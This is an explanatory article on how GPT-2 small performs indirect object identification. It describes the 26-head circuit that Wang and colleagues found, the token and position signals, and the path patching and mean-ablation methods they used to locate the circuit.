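# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small as a landmark of outside research

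## What is indirect object identification, and how does GPT-2 small process a sentence?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here Mary. In November 2022, five researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published an explanation of how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, does this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of the model's ability to do the task to 26 of its 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one word's position to another's.

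The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behavior through its internal computations. Yao and Prakash (2024) write in their course notes, *Circuit Discovery*, that researchers before 2022 mostly studied single features or neurons, and seldom the whole chain of steps behind a task.

In the example, John is the subject, who gives, and Mary is the indirect object, who receives. The rule Wang and colleagues had in mind is to predict whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. In their sentences, that name always appears only once, so a model could get every sentence right by predicting the name that isn't repeated, without working out who gives what to whom.

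### The sentences

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example has 14 of them, counting the comma. Five positions matter enough to have labels:

| Label | Token | Place in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IO | Mary | 2nd token, the indirect object |
| S1 | John | 4th token, first mention of the subject |
| S1+1 | went | 5th token, the one right after S1 |
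| S2 | John | 10th token, second mention of the subject |
| END | to | 14th token, the last before the prediction |

A single sentence would be weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues generated many sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A". They filled the slots at random, drawing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. In 13 of the templates, the subject gives something to the indirect object. In the other two, A and B have a long argument and B then says something to A, so the set is slightly broader than the paper's description, in which the subject always gives something.

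Each template comes in two name orders. The ABBA order puts the indirect object's name first, as in the example, and the BABA order puts the subject's name first (John and Mary, then John, then Mary). If every sentence were ABBA, a model could get a perfect score by repeating the first name. With an even mix of the two orders, that rule is right only half the time.

Every word that fills a slot is a single token. This keeps positions aligned across all sentences from one template, so a researcher can average what the model computes at, for example, S2 over thousands of them. Choosing such words takes some care, because tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space and two tokens ("R" and "alph") without one. No IOI template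 opens with a name, so every name has a space before it.

### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models. It has about 124 million weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input.

Each token first becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. That is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every later component reads from and adds to. Twelve layers follow. In each layer 12 attention heads read the stream and add their outputs to it, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reads the result and adds its own. If *x* is the stream as it enters a layer, and *h*₀ to *h*₁₁ are the layer's heads, then

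*x*′ = *x* + *h*₀(*x*) + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*₁₁(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

and *x*″ goes on to the next layer. The usual shorthand for a head gives the layer first and then the head, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Because each component only adds to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Much of transformer interpretability relies on this, since it lets a researcher isolate one head's term and study what it contributes. The separation is imperfect because the model also rescales the stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this rescaling as roughly a constant factor for any fixed input, which leaves the sum usable.

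At the last position, the model multiplies the final stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Only attention heads can move information, such as a name, from one position in the sentence to another. They move it only forwards, because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. An MLP works on each position separately, expanding the vector there to four times its width, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking it back.

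That restricts how the model could do the task. At IO and S1, the stream can't contain any information that John will come up again. The model can first detect the repetition at S2. Its prediction depends on the stream at END, four tokens later, so heads have to bring there whatever the model uses from the names.

### Inside an attention head

A head at a given position computes a query from the stream at that position. It also computes a key and a value from the stream at that position and at each earlier one. In GPT-2 small, all three are vectors of 64 numbers. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and passes the scores through a softmax. This gives each position a positive attention weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, converts the average back to 768 numbers, and adds it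 to the stream.

An attention head uses four weight matrices, one each for queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that they operate as two pairs. The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, the QK matrix, which determines which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices affect it only through their product, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position.

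Suppose a head at END puts weight 0.8 on Mary and 0.1 on each John. Its output is then 0.8 times the OV matrix applied to the stream at Mary, plus 0.1 times the same matrix applied to the stream at each John. If the OV matrix turns a name's vector into one that raises that name's logit, the head is copying, and here it copies mostly "Mary". But the OV matrix could instead lower the logit of whatever the head attends to, as it does in some heads in the IOI circuit. So seeing where a head attends isn't enough to tell what it does. Because the weights add up to one, anything that takes weight away from the two Johns also adds weight somewhere else.

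Heads in different layers can also work together, because a later head computes its query, keys and values from a stream that already contains the earlier heads' outputs. An earlier head can change where a later one attends by altering its query or keys, or change what information it moves by altering its values. Elhage and colleagues called these Q-, K- and V-composition. Without them, a transformer's heads would each perform a separate look-up.

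### Scoring the choice between two names

Wang and colleagues measured performance mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object's name minus the logit of the subject's name. A positive value means that the model ranks Mary above John. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the logit difference equals the log-odds between the two names.

Over 100,000 generated sentences, the mean logit difference between the right name (the indirect object) and the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, and its mean probability was 49%. At those odds the wrong name would get roughly 1.4%, so most of the remaining probability presumably goes to other tokens, such as "the" or "her".

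Being preferred to John is thus a weaker condition than being the model's top prediction. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied the stricter test, counting a success only when the first word GPT-2 small generated was the indirect object's name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 sentences from their own generator, and its mean over five such sets was 83.3%. In the first set, it failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

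Their scoring treats a wrong name the same as any other wrong word, and their templates and word lists differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Still, the 99.3% figure compares only two candidates from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The logit difference is narrow in the same way. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels in the subtraction, so the measure isolates the choice of Mary over John and leaves out how the model comes to predict a name at all. This is an advantage for finding the components behind that one choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer.

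### Circuits and interventions

A graph can represent the model's whole computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for one behaviour. Nodes can be as small as single neurons, but in the IOI circuit each node is an attention head at a particular position. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but they account for only 1.1% of all head-position pairs because the circuit includes each head only at particular positions.

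The behaviour being studied depends on the dataset. Barez and colleagues class the IOI work as task-level circuit discovery, in which researchers represent a task with a set of examples and average their measurements over it. They contrast this with more recent methods that look for the circuit behind a single prompt. A task-level circuit describes what the model does on average over the examples, and the parts the model uses may vary from one template to the next.

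To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it and watch the logit difference. Two interventions recur throughout the IOI literature.

Ablation, or knockout, replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zero (zero ablation) gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of sentences. This removes information about which name a head is writing but keeps the information that it writes a name.

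Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. If the logit difference then falls, the component carried information that differs between the two inputs.

The choice of the second input therefore determines what a patching experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with IOI sentences. Replacing "Mary and John" with "John and Mary" while John remains the giver changes only the names' positions, so only components that depend on position will show an effect. Putting new names in the same positions reveals components that depend on which names appear. Neither experiment would find a component that responds only to the sentence being in English.

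### Induction heads

The circuit includes induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had already found and named in two-layer transformers with no MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, the head raises the logit of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat".

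The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. In the IOI example, A is "John" and B is "went". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "went" attends one step back and records in the stream at "went" that the preceding token was "John". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "John" matches this record, so the head attends to "went" and copies it. A single layer can't do this, because the stream at "went" initially contains nothing that matches the second "John". This is an example of K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys.

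Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test on random tokens repeated in the same order. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random sequences make the test hard because knowing which words tend to follow which doesn't help. They also argued that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text. The evidence was causal in small attention-only models and largely correlational in large ones.

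*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that these heads are regular attention heads that acquire the behaviour during standard training.

The induction rule alone gives no useful answer on the IOI sentence. After the second "John", it favours "went" and makes no use of "Mary". Wang and colleagues nonetheless found induction heads in the circuit, where the heads' output serves a different purpose.

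## How does the circuit choose the right name?

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit implements an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" assigns a main class of attention heads to each step, though the match is loose. Duplicate Token Heads detect that John has appeared before, S-Inhibition Heads turn later heads' attention away from John, and Name Mover Heads copy the name they still attend to. No class is assigned to list the names. The circuit removes attention to John, but his name stays in the residual stream at S1 and S2 throughout.

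Four more classes support these three or work against them:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1 | Mark John as repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1+1 | The same, by another route |
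| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from John |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raise Mary's logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lower Mary's logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Mostly take over the copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

That makes 26 heads. The abstracts Wang and colleagues posted for the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS give 28, also in seven classes. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

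The class names describe what the heads do in IOI sentences, but many of the heads do other things elsewhere. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that head 10.2, one of the backups, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. They estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have at least two tasks.

### Detecting the repetition

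At first, the residual stream at S2 contains "John" but no information about the other "John" six tokens earlier. Two groups of heads add this information in different ways.

Duplicate Token Heads attend from S2 to S1. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are in the model's first layer, so their only input is the token and position vectors. Head 3.0, three layers later, also attends from S2 to S1.

To see whether these heads do the same outside IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. They measured how much each head attended from a token to its earlier occurrence. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three by this measure, so they respond to repeated tokens in general, not only to names.

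Head 0.10 didn't stand out in this test. On ordinary web text it attended strongly to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to the name's earlier occurrence. In IOI sentences it also attended somewhat to the tokens in between, which is why the paper calls it fuzzy.

The other route is induction. The Previous Token Heads mark "went" as coming after "John", and the Induction Heads at S2 use this mark to attend to "went". The random-token test supports both roles. Previous Token Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the current token's previous occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

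The evidence for the two fuzzy Induction Heads is weaker. Head 5.8 gives S1+1 less than 0.1 of its attention, although only the token at the start of the text gets more. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 but also to tokens before the subject.

An experiment by Kissane and colleagues suggests why the circuit includes induction head 5.5 but not 5.1, another induction head in the same layer. They varied how many consecutive tokens repeated before the token to be predicted. With one repeated token, head 5.5 already put about 0.7 of its attention on the predicted continuation, while 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. Head 5.1 rose above 0.7 only when two or more tokens repeated. In the IOI example, "John" follows "and" the first time and a comma the second, so the repeat is only one token long and 5.1 would respond only weakly.

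All this is finished by the end of layer 6. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, point out that by then the information about John's first mention has reached S2 and no later head has moved it to another position. The model has therefore detected the repetition at a position where it doesn't yet have to predict a name. This also makes S2 after layer 6 a convenient place to intervene.

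### Turning attention away from John

The four S-Inhibition Heads, in layers 7 and 8, move the information about the repetition to END. Their attention from END to S2 averages 0.51. They write to the residual stream, from which the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10 compute their queries, so the S-Inhibition Heads can influence the choice of name without writing any name to the output themselves.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching only what these four heads contribute to the Name Movers' queries. They replaced that contribution with the one from a sentence with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. The Name Movers then attended more to S1, John's first mention, and less to IO. In the intact model, therefore, the four heads reduce attention to S1, which is why they are called S-Inhibition Heads.

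The fuzzy heads also influence the S-Inhibition Heads, mainly by altering the keys at S2, which affect how strongly the S-Inhibition Heads attend there. They contribute little to what the S-Inhibition Heads copy from S2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the altered keys amplify the information from the other Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

The model uses separate heads to detect the repetition and to act on it. *Detection Without Suppression* followed 15 training runs across two families of models and found that these two abilities can develop at different times. Accuracy on IOI fell below chance during training before it recovered. During this dip in Pythia-160M, the S-Inhibition Heads didn't yet have much effect. A linear classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from the activations at S2 whether the name was a repeat, but the model chose the right name only 41% of the time.

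The 99% is less impressive given that the same kind of classifier reached about 89% on a model with random weights. An intervention in the same work gives stronger evidence. Replacing the second mention with a name that wasn't a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip, but lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery. So repetition first pushed the model towards the repeated name, and only later away from it.

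### Copying Mary

On average, the three Name Movers put 0.59 of their attention on IO. Attention alone doesn't show that they copy "Mary", so Wang and colleagues used two methods to check what the heads write.

On 500 sentences, "Interpretability in the Wild" compared how much a Name Mover attended to a name with how far its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81 for both the subject's name and the indirect object's. A Name Mover copies either name in the same way, raising the logit of whichever one it attends to, so the choice between them comes from where the head attends.

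The other check is the copy score, which tests a head's OV matrix (the part that determines what the head writes) without using its actual attention. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first layer's MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name. They then converted the result into logits with the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that passed this check.

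All three Name Movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Placing the name among the top five tokens in the whole vocabulary this reliably is strong evidence that these heads copy names in general. But the score idealises how the heads work in the model, where they never attend to a single token alone and they read the stream in layers 9 and 10, after many other components have added to it.

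The two Negative Name Movers attend to names as the Name Movers do but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their OV matrix reversed, they had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. So the circuit contains heads that reliably lower the logit of the right answer, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.

Kissane and colleagues found some of the same heads with a different method, sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a model's activations down into a sum of a few recurring "features". They looked at which heads contributed to each feature on ordinary text. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 contributed the most to features that raise the logit of a name from earlier in the text, and 10.7 the most to features that suppress an earlier word. Head 3.0 stood out in features for repeated tokens. This is good support for the labels because the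 features didn't come from IOI sentences.

### Separating position from name

The S-Inhibition Heads could turn attention away from John in two ways. Their output could identify the name, so that the Name Movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs, or it could identify the position of John's first mention, so that the Name Movers attend less to that position whatever name is there. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls these the token signal and the position signal. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) paraphrases the combined output as "do not attend to this position / this token identity".

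In a normal IOI sentence both signals favour Mary, which makes it impossible to tell them apart. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the output of all four S-Inhibition Heads with their output on a different one. They built the replacement sentences by combining three changes:

- Replacing both names with random ones, in the same places. This keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant.
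- Swapping the first two names, so that "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary" while John remains the giver. This keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal.
- Making Mary the giver, so that the sentence has "Mary and John" and then "Mary". This inverts both.

Counting the original sentences, the combinations give six datasets. The table below shows them for the running example, with Anna and Paul as the random names. In every row, the model itself reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a positive number means it prefers Mary.

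| Names in the sentence that supplies the heads' output | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John | Original (+1) | Original (+1) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | Original (+1) | Random (0) | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Original (+1) | Inverted (−1) | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | Inverted (−1) | Original (+1) | −0.99 | −1.32 |
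| Anna and Paul … Anna | Inverted (−1) | Random (0) | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted (−1) | Inverted (−1) | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The name and position signals both matter, but position matters more. When the heads' output comes from a sentence about Anna and Paul, with the repeated name in the same position, the model keeps 69% of its preference for Mary. When the output contains the right name but the wrong position, the model prefers John. When both are inverted, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it originally preferred Mary, because the Name Movers now attend to S1 and copy the name there.

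The fitted values come from a formula that simply adds the two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 *S*<sub>pos</sub> + 0.99 *S*<sub>tok</sub>

Here *S*<sub>pos</sub> is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The position signal has about 2.3 times the weight of the token signal. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the baseline, but the rounded coefficients in the formula give closer to 8%.

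The formula works well for something so simple, but the fitted value is too low in all six rows. Adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the mean error from 0.28 to 0.10. So the model seems to favour Mary slightly, which neither signal explains, and with the constant included, the sum of the two effects fits the data very closely. However, we can't infer much about individual sentences from six averages.

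The two signals also seem to have different origins. Wang and colleagues patched the output of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads in the same way. Altering the position signal there caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Altering only the repeated name, and not its position, caused less than 8% of that drop.

The token signal therefore can't depend much on those earlier heads. The S-Inhibition Heads most likely copy it directly from S2, where the residual stream has contained "John" from the start. Some later summaries, including those by Huang and Hahn and in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the Duplicate Token Heads as passing on both the name and its position. These heads may pass on the name, but the patching result suggests that the circuit makes little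 use of that copy.

### Why a pointer differs from a copy

Wang and colleagues call the position signal a pointer, a programming term for a value that gives the location of a piece of information rather than the information itself. The Name Movers, by contrast, copy the name.

To steer attention by name, the model needs a distinct signal for every name, because a copy of "John" is useful only in a sentence about John. A pointer to the second name in the sentence works equally well for John or Paul, but it has to match the layout of the sentence in which the model uses it. If the names swap places, the pointer leads to the wrong one, as happened in the rows with an inverted position signal.

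In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found more direct evidence of a pointer by analyzing the weights. They split the OV matrix of each S-Inhibition Head into 64 components, each able to write along only one direction in the residual stream. In each head, one component matched the query side of Name Mover 9.9 far better than the rest. Removing this component generally reduced the gap between 9.9's attention to IO and to S1 by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect.

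Next they replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along the head's best-matching direction, varying the vector's length and sign. They did this on 200 sentences, half with the indirect object's name first. One sign made head 9.9 attend less to the first name and the other made it attend less to the second, whichever name was the right answer. The vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names in the sentence, so it can't have worked by identifying John.

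How much the model's choice depends on these directions is less certain. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the values along them between pairs of minimally different sentences, the average logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the preferred name changed in only 35% of cases. So the swap typically removed the preference for the right name without creating an equally strong one for the wrong name.

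### What does the position signal measure?

"Position" could mean several things: the token's number in the text, its distance from S2, or its order among the names. Wang and colleagues tested only the first. They replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' output with output from sentences with longer openings, where every name came later but the distance between S1 and S2 was the same. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57, against 3.56 before), which rules out the token's number. The longer openings also left the order of the names unchanged, so the experiment couldn't distinguish order from distance. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly the distance from S2 back to S1, and called the question one of the most interesting their work left open. Variengien, one of the authors, repeated this expectation in an online reply to a reader, but said the evidence was quite small.

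Wang and colleagues also didn't explain how Induction Heads supply positions, and they wrote that they hadn't investigated it. Ordinary induction would copy the word "went" here, not a position.

Kissane and colleagues later investigated what the signal measures. They decomposed the output of layer 5's attention at S2 into features and removed them one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed. All three respond to repeated tokens and depend on the word "and". One matters when the repeated name first appeared after "and" (ABBA sentences, such as the example), and the other two matter when it first appeared before "and" (BABA sentences).

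They therefore hypothesized that the signal encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They tested this without the autoencoders by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from altered sentences. They measured the logit difference on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting those outputs and 100% is the result of leaving them intact. When they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they only replaced "and" with "alongside", 43% remained.

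The 93% is hard to reconcile with a signal based on distance, since the filler changed the distance between S1 and S2. The result of replacing "and" is less clear-cut. With five further substitutes, between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus") of the signal remained, perhaps because the model treats other joining words in a similar way.

The finding also suggests how ordinary induction could supply a position. John is followed by "went" in "When Mary and John went", but by "and" in "When John and Mary went". Huang and Hahn therefore treat "S1 comes before IO" and "S1+1 is 'and'" as equivalent descriptions. An Induction Head that only moves information about the word after John to S2 would also carry information about the order of the names. This fits the known behaviour of induction heads, but it doesn't explain how the Duplicate Token Heads get the same information, since they attend to John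 and not to the following word. Kissane and colleagues found a feature related to "and" in layer 3 as well, where head 3.0 is.

Their work also suggests that the name "S-Inhibition" is incomplete. They examined how one path, from layer 5 through S-Inhibition Head 8.6 to Name Mover 9.9, affects 9.9's attention to the second name in the sentence. In ABBA sentences the second name is the subject, and the path lowers attention to it, as the label implies. In BABA sentences the second name is the indirect object, and the path raises attention to it. So the head works partly by promoting the right name directly. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variance in the attention scores along this path, leaving 38% unexplained.

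Other gaps concern how the heads work. Wang and colleagues didn't have time to check in the weights how Duplicate Token Heads recognise that two tokens are the same, or whether they copy information from the position vectors. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda lists both the recognition of repeats and the encoding of positions among problems that Variengien proposed for others to take up. The S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2 from END, four tokens later. The fuzzy heads contribute to this through the keys, but Wang and colleagues say that they don't understand this pattern.

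## How were the heads found?

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for the heads that write the answer, then for the heads that influence those, and so on back to the first mention of John. At each step they needed to know how much one head affects another, or the output, without counting effects that pass through other heads. Ordinary activation patching can't measure that, so they developed a narrower form of it called path patching.

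### What ordinary patching mixes together

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on the example sentence but replaces the output of head 8.6 with its output on a different sentence, and the logit difference falls. The head might have been raising Mary's logit directly or changing what the heads in layers 9 to 11 do. The experiment measures only the combined effect, so it can't distinguish between the two.

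Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and boosts or partly cancels its effect. To tell them apart, a researcher has to patch only the direct connection from A to the output.

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work through the Name Movers. The Name Movers write directly to the output, but what they write also affects the Negative Name Movers in later layers. Ordinary patching of Name Mover 9.9 would therefore measure its own contribution plus the resulting change in heads such as 10.7.

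*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, tests how well ordinary patching finds the heads for this task. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", ran the model on the changed sentence, and restored one head at a time to its output on the original. They averaged over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the measure, they detected seven of the 13 heads they were looking for: one of three Name Movers, three of four S-Inhibition Heads, both Negative Name Movers, one of two Induction Heads, and neither Duplicate Token Head.

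The method missed some heads, but every head it detected was in the published circuit. They concluded that finding the whole circuit took both path patching and a lot of manual inspection. But the misses were also partly due to the choice of sentence. When they changed the first two names instead of the third, almost every variant of ordinary patching found all three Name Movers.

### Path patching in four passes

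Path patching uses an original sentence, an altered sentence, a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is an attention head. Each receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. In the search for the circuit, the original was always an IOI sentence, and the altered version replaced its names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to".

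The method then runs the model four times:

1. Run the altered sentence and store the sender's output.
2. Run the original sentence and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its output from pass 2, except the sender, which gets its output from pass 1. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original sentence once more with no heads frozen, but give the receiver the value recorded in pass 3. Measure the logit difference.

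If *R*\* is the value recorded in pass 3 and LD is the logit difference, the effect of sender *h* on receiver *R* is

effect(*h* → *R*) = LD(original, with *R* set to *R*\*) − LD(original)

A negative effect means that the path normally shifts the model's output toward "Mary". Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Freezing the heads in pass 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head. The model still recomputes its MLPs and layer norms, so they can respond to the sender's changed output. Path patching therefore counts an effect as direct if it doesn't pass through another attention head, even if it reaches the prediction only through an MLP.

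In one example, head 9.9 is the sender and the logits are the receiver. In pass 1, the model runs on the sentence about Anna, Paul and Lucy, so head 9.9's output at END contains nothing about Mary. In pass 2, the model runs on the original sentence, and head 9.9 attends mostly to Mary and writes her name.

In pass 3, nothing changes until layer 9, where head 9.9 contributes its output from the altered sentence. The heads in layers 10 and 11 would normally respond to this, but they are frozen. So Name Mover 10.0 still copies "Mary", and head 10.7 still lowers the "Mary" logit by the same amount. The MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11 and the final layer norm do respond. The final residual stream therefore differs from the original only because of 9.9's changed output, which reaches it directly or through those MLPs.

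Pass 4 turns this stream into logits. Because the logits are the receiver, there is no later component for the patch to affect, so this pass adds nothing new. The logit difference drops sharply, which means that head 9.9 raises Mary's logit relative to John's without acting through later heads.

The fourth pass matters when the receiver is further from the output. If the sender is head 8.6 and the receivers are the Name Movers' queries, pass 3 records the queries that the Name Movers would compute if 8.6 had its output from the prompt about Anna, Paul and Lucy. In pass 4 the Name Movers use those queries, so they attend to different names and their output changes, and later heads respond as usual. Head 8.6 keeps its original output in this pass, so the measurement excludes its direct effect on the logits.

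### Why three unrelated names?

The altered sentences come from what Wang and colleagues called the ABC distribution, which uses the same templates as the IOI sentences but fills them with three different random names. This preserves the grammar but removes everything the IOI task depends on: which names appear, which one is repeated, and the fact that any name is repeated. With three different names, no single one is the obvious recipient.

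The researchers also used the ABC sentences for ablation. Path patching takes a head's output from one ABC sentence, whereas mean ablation takes its average output over many. They computed a separate average for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have blurred grammatical information unrelated to the task.

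Zero ablation probably gave noisy results because zero is an arbitrary value that a head normally never outputs. Later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head has no role in choosing a name.

The choice of sentences to average over also caused problems. In early versions of the work, the researchers averaged over IOI sentences and found that ablating the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads made little difference. This was odd, since these heads were supposed to detect the repetition.

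The reason is easiest to see in a simplified picture. Suppose the output of one of these heads at S2 is a sum *c* + *r* + *v*, where *c* is the same in every sentence of the template, *r* is present whenever the name is a repeat, and *v* varies with the particular name and averages to zero. The three ways of removing the head then leave different things behind:

| Replacement | What remains |
| --- | --- |
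| Zero | Nothing, not even *c* |
| Average over IOI sentences | *c* + *r* |
| Average over ABC sentences | *c* |

Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so *r* survives the averaging. The early ablations therefore removed the information about which name was repeated, but later heads still received the information that a name was repeated. A head that writes this information can look dispensable because its average output already contains it. Averaging over ABC sentences avoids this problem because no name repeats in them.

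In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) give an example of why it also helps to preserve the grammar. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", with N a number from 0 to 100, and looked for heads that use the value of N. When they added random noise to the number before it reached head 5.6, the chance that the model continued with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they patched in a different number, the chance was 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. These heads probably help the model detect that a number has just appeared, whatever its value, and replacing one number with another would not affect that role. Similarly, an ABC sentence has a name wherever the IOI sentence has one.

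However, such a broad change can't show what a head responds to. A head could stand out because it depends on the names, their order or the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring a model and broad ones when confirming a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues mostly did the reverse, using the broad change to find the heads and then narrower ones to separate the position signal from the token signal in the S-Inhibition Heads' output.

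### The search, from the output backwards

The table lists the experiments in order. In each, the sender was every head in turn, at the position given.

| Sender's position | Receiver | Heads that stood out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| END | Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (raise the logit difference); 10.7, 11.10 (lower it) |
| END | Queries of the three Name Movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S2 | Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
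| S2 | Keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| S1+1 | Keys of the Induction Heads | 2.2, 4.11 |
| END | Logits, after ablation of the Name Movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference drop, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise. Wang and colleagues then looked at where these heads attend and what they write, and named the first three Name Movers and the other two Negative Name Movers.

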